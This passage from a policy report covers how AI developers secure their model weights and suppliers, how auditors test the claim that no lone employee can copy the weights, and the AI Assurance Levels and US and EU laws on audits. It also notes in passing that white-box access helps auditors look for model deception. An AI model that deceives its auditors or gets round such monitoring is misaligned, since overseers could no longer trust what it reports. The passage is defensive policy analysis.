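| Control, where stricter separation is necessary | Cleared US citizens exercise most of the owner's votes |

A developer could borrow this sliding scale. A tracker supplier with a small foreign investor might only have to report changes. One under foreign control might have to supply software that runs entirely on the developer's machines, with no remote support. The requirement for early notice of sale talks is also worth copying, because if the developer hears only after the deal closes, a buyer it hasn't vetted will already control the supplier.

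The defence rules are an imperfect template for developers because they rely on government inspectors and the threat of losing classified contracts, while a developer has only its contract and its bargaining power. Very large suppliers may refuse its terms. The rules are also designed to detect foreign influence, so they would not have flagged SpaceX buying Cursor. A developer that judges its own suppliers could label a competitor's product a security risk for commercial reasons, so it should record its evidence and show it to an outside reviewer.

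### Country bans or checks on behaviour

A ban on suppliers from certain countries is easy to apply, and it addresses a risk that behaviour checks can miss. A company with an excellent record may still receive a secret order from its government. Monitoring its software's behaviour would miss the company's compliance unless it left a visible trace.

But a ban on Chinese or Russian suppliers would have prevented none of the incidents in the table. Mixpanel, LiteLLM and Mercor are US companies, and Irregular has offices in Israel and the United States. The sample is biased towards criminal attacks, because criminals often advertise what they stole and intelligence agencies don't. It still shows that a supplier's nationality is a poor predictor of whether its staff will fall for phishing or connect a test machine to the internet.

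Ownership is most useful for deciding how much technical protection a tool needs. If a program runs without any outside connection and the AI developer has inspected its code, a hostile owner has few ways to get data out. The owner could still hide a flaw in the program, but so could a hacker who broke into a trusted supplier. It is reasonable to refuse a supplier controlled by a hostile state if its tool needs live access to readable weights or every customer's prompts and nobody can limit that access. In that case, the developer should also ask whether any supplier needs that much access.

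The same distinction applies to a supplier's employees. The US definition of a Covered Person, drawn from Executive Order 14117, depends mainly on ownership, employer and place of residence. A Chinese citizen who lives in California is not covered unless the government names them. OpenAI's terms go further in one respect by barring suppliers from sourcing staff in countries experiencing active armed conflict. Read literally, this excludes an engineer in Ukraine however good her record is. She may be easier to threaten in a war zone, but a developer could address that risk by giving her no access to sensitive data.

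### When the foreign supplier is American

For a French developer or a Brazilian evaluator, a US cloud company is a foreign supplier. In June 2025, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs told a French Senate inquiry that he could not rule out US authorities obtaining French citizens' data without French approval. Storing the data in Paris doesn't remove this risk if a company under US jurisdiction still controls it. Choosing a supplier from a neutral country doesn't guarantee safety either. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to governments while the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned it.

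Users outside the United States could also lose a tool they depend on because of a US sanction, a company's new policy or a dispute between two Californian firms, and they have little influence over any of these. The Cursor decision could affect a programmer in Nairobi as much as one in San Francisco.

A European developer can use the same vetting procedure. It can hold its own encryption keys, require essential software to keep working if the supplier's servers stop responding, and ask its US suppliers to challenge overbroad government requests, as OpenAI asks its own suppliers to do. It can also keep a second supplier in another country ready. A second supplier costs money and gives attackers another company to break into, so this makes most sense for tools whose sudden loss would stop the developer's work.

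## Checking that the protections hold

A developer can vet its staff and suppliers, divide its network and encrypt its weights, and still be wrong about how well these measures work. Everyone else has to rely on the developer's own assessment unless an outsider can check the protections.

A developer that has introduced two-person approval and split its keys might claim that no single employee can copy the weights. One employee who managed to copy them alone would disprove this, but the claim can't be proved from the fact that honest employees haven't copied them, however many there are.

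### Five ways to test one claim

An auditor usually starts with documents, such as the access policy, the list of roles and last year's security review. They show what the company has decided to do and who is responsible. If the policy lets a storage administrator approve her own requests, a claim that access requires two people is false, and the auditor doesn't need to test it further. A policy that does require a second approver isn't evidence that the company follows the rule in practice.

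Configuration checks show what the systems allow. The auditor takes the permission settings from each machine that stores weights and has a program list every account that could read the weights on its own, including accounts that could do so by resetting a colleague's password. This is strong evidence about those machines, but it misses an old checkpoint on a server that nobody mentioned. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) warns that an auditor can be right about the system they examined and wrong about the company. For example, a developer may protect the service its customers use but leave its experiment tracker or weight storage exposed. A thief could use the list of accounts to choose whom to target, so the auditor should leave it on the developer's machines.

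Staff interviews can reveal what people do when the rules get in their way. An auditor might ask a storage administrator how she would move a checkpoint at 3 a.m. if her approver did not answer the phone. If she says the team keeps a shared emergency password, the auditor has found a workaround that would not appear in the policy. But interviews can miss weaknesses, because staff may not know about them or may be afraid to describe them, and a manager can choose who gets interviewed.

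In an attack exercise, testers try to get past the protections. The developer could put a file of random numbers, as large as the real weights, in the same storage under the same protections. It would then give a tester an ordinary engineer's account and laptop and ask her to get the file out of the building. Nothing valuable leaves if she succeeds, and the developer learns whether its alarms went off.

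A failed test attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a lone employee has some way to copy the weights, and that each team of testers has a 30% chance of finding it if it exists. If three independent teams all fail, the auditor's estimate should fall to about 26%. These figures are invented, but they show why a developer should not present one failed attack as proof that the weights are secure. If the developer forbids the testers to trick staff, or tells its security team which week the test will happen, the exercise will also miss attacks that a real thief would use.

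All these checks go out of date. If an engineer gives an account too much access for two weeks, an auditor who checks the settings on one random day a year has a 3.8% chance of picking one of those days. A program that rechecks the settings every hour and reports changes to the auditor would almost certainly catch the mistake, if it covers the right machine and nobody has tampered with its reports. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the facts behind them change.

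### The AI Assurance Levels

A shallow audit and a thorough one can reach the same conclusion, such as "we found no serious weakness". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show readers how far to trust such a conclusion. The levels measure the auditor's confidence, which could be high even if the auditor found that a company's security was terrible. RAND's security levels instead describe the protection itself.

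The table applies the four levels to the claim about copying weights. The conclusions in the third column are invented examples.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor might conclude | How the claim could still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Spends a few weeks or months on one system, with some internal documents and a few interviews | "The policy requires two approvals, and key staff described it the same way" | Staff ignore the policy, and the auditor has taken the company's word |
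| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months on records, log samples and interviews across departments | "In the systems we sampled, no account could copy the weights alone" | The weakness is in a system outside the sample, or somebody hid it |
| AAL-3, high | Stays for years, monitors continuously and can examine anything | "We checked every known store and have seen no such account since March" | Somebody has compromised the monitoring, or several parties are colluding |
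| AAL-4, very high | Uses several independent teams, surprise inspections and tests of the hardware | "We found no way to do it, even assuming that the company was trying to deceive us" | Somebody has invented a wholly new way to evade the checks |

The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 matters a lot for this claim. If a developer has 40 systems that can read the weights, and one has a forgotten administrator account, an auditor who inspects 10 at random has a 25% chance of including it. To reach 95%, the auditor would have to inspect 38. An AAL-2 auditor can improve the odds by starting with backups and old research machines, where faults are more likely, but cannot honestly say "no employee" about systems that nobody checked.

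Brundage and colleagues suggest AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the upper levels several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, and would gain from demand for it. Even so, the prices are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

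The levels fit questions about a model's behaviour better than questions about theft. AAL-3 gives auditors white-box access to every model, which would help them look for deception but is unnecessary for finding out whether an employee can copy the weights. It could also increase the number of people able to copy them. An auditor checking weight security needs deep access to permissions, logs and staff, but not to the weights themselves.

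### What the developers have promised

Security auditors need a standard to measure against, and the developers' published frameworks are an obvious choice. But the commitments that developers published in 2025 differ widely.

Anthropic said that its ASL-3 protections, introduced in May 2025, would guard against non-state attackers. Shortly before announcing them, it narrowed the standard so that it no longer covered insiders who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. Those insiders are most of the people the claim about copying is meant to cover, so Anthropic could have met its standard even if one of them, acting alone, could have taken the weights.

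OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required stronger security for models that reached its "High" capability threshold, and listed regular third-party security audits among the possible controls. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matched dangerous capabilities to levels on RAND's scale, but presented those levels as recommendations for the whole industry.

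In its February 2025 framework, Meta limited access to its riskiest models to a small group of experts and promised to protect those models from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. That wording lets Meta decide that a control costs too much. In August 2025 xAI said its security was sufficient to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. xAI's statement was the easiest of these to test because it described security the company said it already had.

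Developers can rewrite these documents whenever they like, and Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026. An auditor therefore has to record which version the company was meant to follow, and readers should check what changed just before a company announced it had met its own standard.

Outsiders have publicly verified very little of this. The evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic admitted in 2026 mostly studied how models behave and how the companies monitor them, and none has published a test of whether an employee could copy the weights. The outside review of the Hugging Face break-in covered only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, according to Goyal and colleagues. Hacktron AI's break-in at OpenAI came closer to an independent attack exercise, but it reached code rather than weights.

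### Who can demand access by law

The legal rules differ on who can demand access, who has to protect what the developer hands over, and what happens after a theft.

| Law | Who may demand access | Who must protect the material | What happens if someone steals weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, or experts it appoints | Everyone involved in applying the law | Developers that signed the code of practice report serious breaches within five days |
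| California's SB 53 | The law gives no regulator or auditor a right to inspect models | The state keeps incident reports out of public-records requests | The developer reports within 15 days, but only if the theft leads to death or injury |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Outside auditors, and verifiers licensed by the government | Auditors, verifiers and the government office that receives reports | The developer reports within 72 hours, whether or not anyone is hurt |

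The EU has the strongest powers of access already in law. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. It can do so when documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks to the EU as a whole. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

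In return, Article 78 allows officials to request only what is strictly necessary and requires them to protect it against cyberattack and delete it when they no longer need it. A developer that refuses access on security grounds therefore has to explain why these protections, or a test on its own machines, would not be enough.

The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to have adequate cybersecurity, but doesn't define "adequate". The security chapter of the EU's code of practice adds detail by requiring signatories to state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and to include insiders among them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, but can show that it does in another way.

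California's law requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and to follow what they publish. But it defines a reportable incident so narrowly that a developer would not have to tell the state if a thief copied a model and did nothing visible with it. Goyal and colleagues note that even the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has a related frontier-safety law, SB 315.

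In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent external auditors, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The accord is voluntary, so an auditor cannot go to court if a company turns it away. Companies also keep considerable control over what auditors see and what the public learns.

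### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would create two kinds of outside check. The first would apply to frontier model developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. Each would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its published framework, including the part on protecting weights.

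A company can easily pass this kind of audit by promising little. The bill tries to prevent this by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for the frameworks. It would also require the largest developers, those with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, to have a licensed verifier judge whether their protections are good enough.

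For the verifier, "good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is an awkward test for security because the developer of a very useful model could argue that weak protection of the weights is acceptable. A requirement to stop a named class of attacker would be easier to check.

Auditors and verifiers could demand access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. A developer could make the annual auditor work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. Its restrictions on a verifier would have to be "narrowly tailored" to protecting trade secrets and confidential business information, and the verifier would have to describe any serious limits in its report. A developer that refused a verifier access could be fined up to $1 million a day. Refusing for 30 days might cost it $30 million, which one of the largest developers could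 find cheaper than a damaging report.

The bill counts unauthorised access to the weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. It also counts "loss of control" of a model, which might well cover the Hugging Face break-in. Some of its other deadlines are too slow for a serious security hole. A developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it planned to act on an assessment, but a thief with a fast connection could copy the weights in hours. The verifier would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

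The Secretary could then suspend work on the model. This power could be misused, for instance against a company that had annoyed the government. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, each order would have to state its basis and would expire after 45 or 90 days, and the developer could challenge it in court. The summary also says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on frontier transparency, audits or incident reporting, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.

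The bill is unlikely to become law in this form. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was introduced and referred to two House committees on 23 July. In September its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico reporting that by 1 December Trahan, the Democratic sponsor, was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would override only less strict state laws.

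Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January has to start again. Frank Pallone, a Democrat, is then in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee, one of the two committees that received the bill (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*).

### Who checks the auditor

An auditor may be incompetent, careless with secrets or too friendly with the company that pays it. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide reports that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture may do the work well, but it could lose a valuable partner if its report is harsh. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

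Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation, in which an outside body certifies that auditors are competent and independent. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created it in 2002 after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been fully licensed.

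The board's record partly supports both sides of the argument. In 2023, nearly half of the audits its staff inspected had serious deficiencies. Inspectors seek out risky audits, so the figure overstates how common bad ones are. It still shows that licensed professionals often do poor work, and that an inspector with access to their files can find it.

There are good arguments against accrediting AI auditors now. Few people can do the work, and a slow or expensive licence could exclude the small organisations that have found real faults. Established firms might help write rules that suit them. A list of approved tests could go out of date within months while auditors keep using it, and Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that auditing could become a checkbox exercise.

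Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, thinks competition can solve the last problem. Fathom (2026) praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing rival verifiers, leaving them free to improve their methods, and letting the government revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. But the developers would choose and pay the verifiers, so a verifier could also compete by being lenient. Disasters are too rare to expose this quickly. If a lenient verifier had three clients, each with a 1% chance a year of a catastrophe that revealed its mistakes, it could operate for about 33 years on average before the first one.

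Repeating some of the work would expose a bad verifier much sooner. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to check the first one's findings. For the claim about copying weights, a second team could repeat the attack exercise without seeing the first team's notes. If the first team had declared it impossible to copy the weights out and the second team did it in a week, the Under Secretary would have good reason to examine the first team's licence.

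The bill also limits verifiers' liability. Suppose a verifier carelessly let a thief take the weights, and the thief used them in an attack that killed people. On a plain reading, the victims could sue a licensed verifier only if they could show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be necessary, since one disaster could bankrupt any organisation that accepted the work. But this protection gives verifiers less reason to spend money on their own security, so the licensing rules would have to require good security.

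The regulator needs checking too, because it would hold descriptions of every leading laboratory's weaknesses in one government office. The Under Secretary would receive a report on each of the largest developers at least every six months and could demand the unredacted files. The breach at the Office of Personnel Management showed how badly such a collection can leak. The Under Secretary's office could reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive findings on the developers' premises and keeping only its conclusions.

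The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, report each year on whether the verifiers were independent of the AI industry. No institution is perfectly trustworthy, including that office, so it is more realistic to use several checkers with different employers and different reasons to find fault. If two checkers each had a 20% chance of missing a serious weakness, both would miss it only 4% of the time, provided that their errors were independent, which they would not be if both relied on the same list of systems from the developer.
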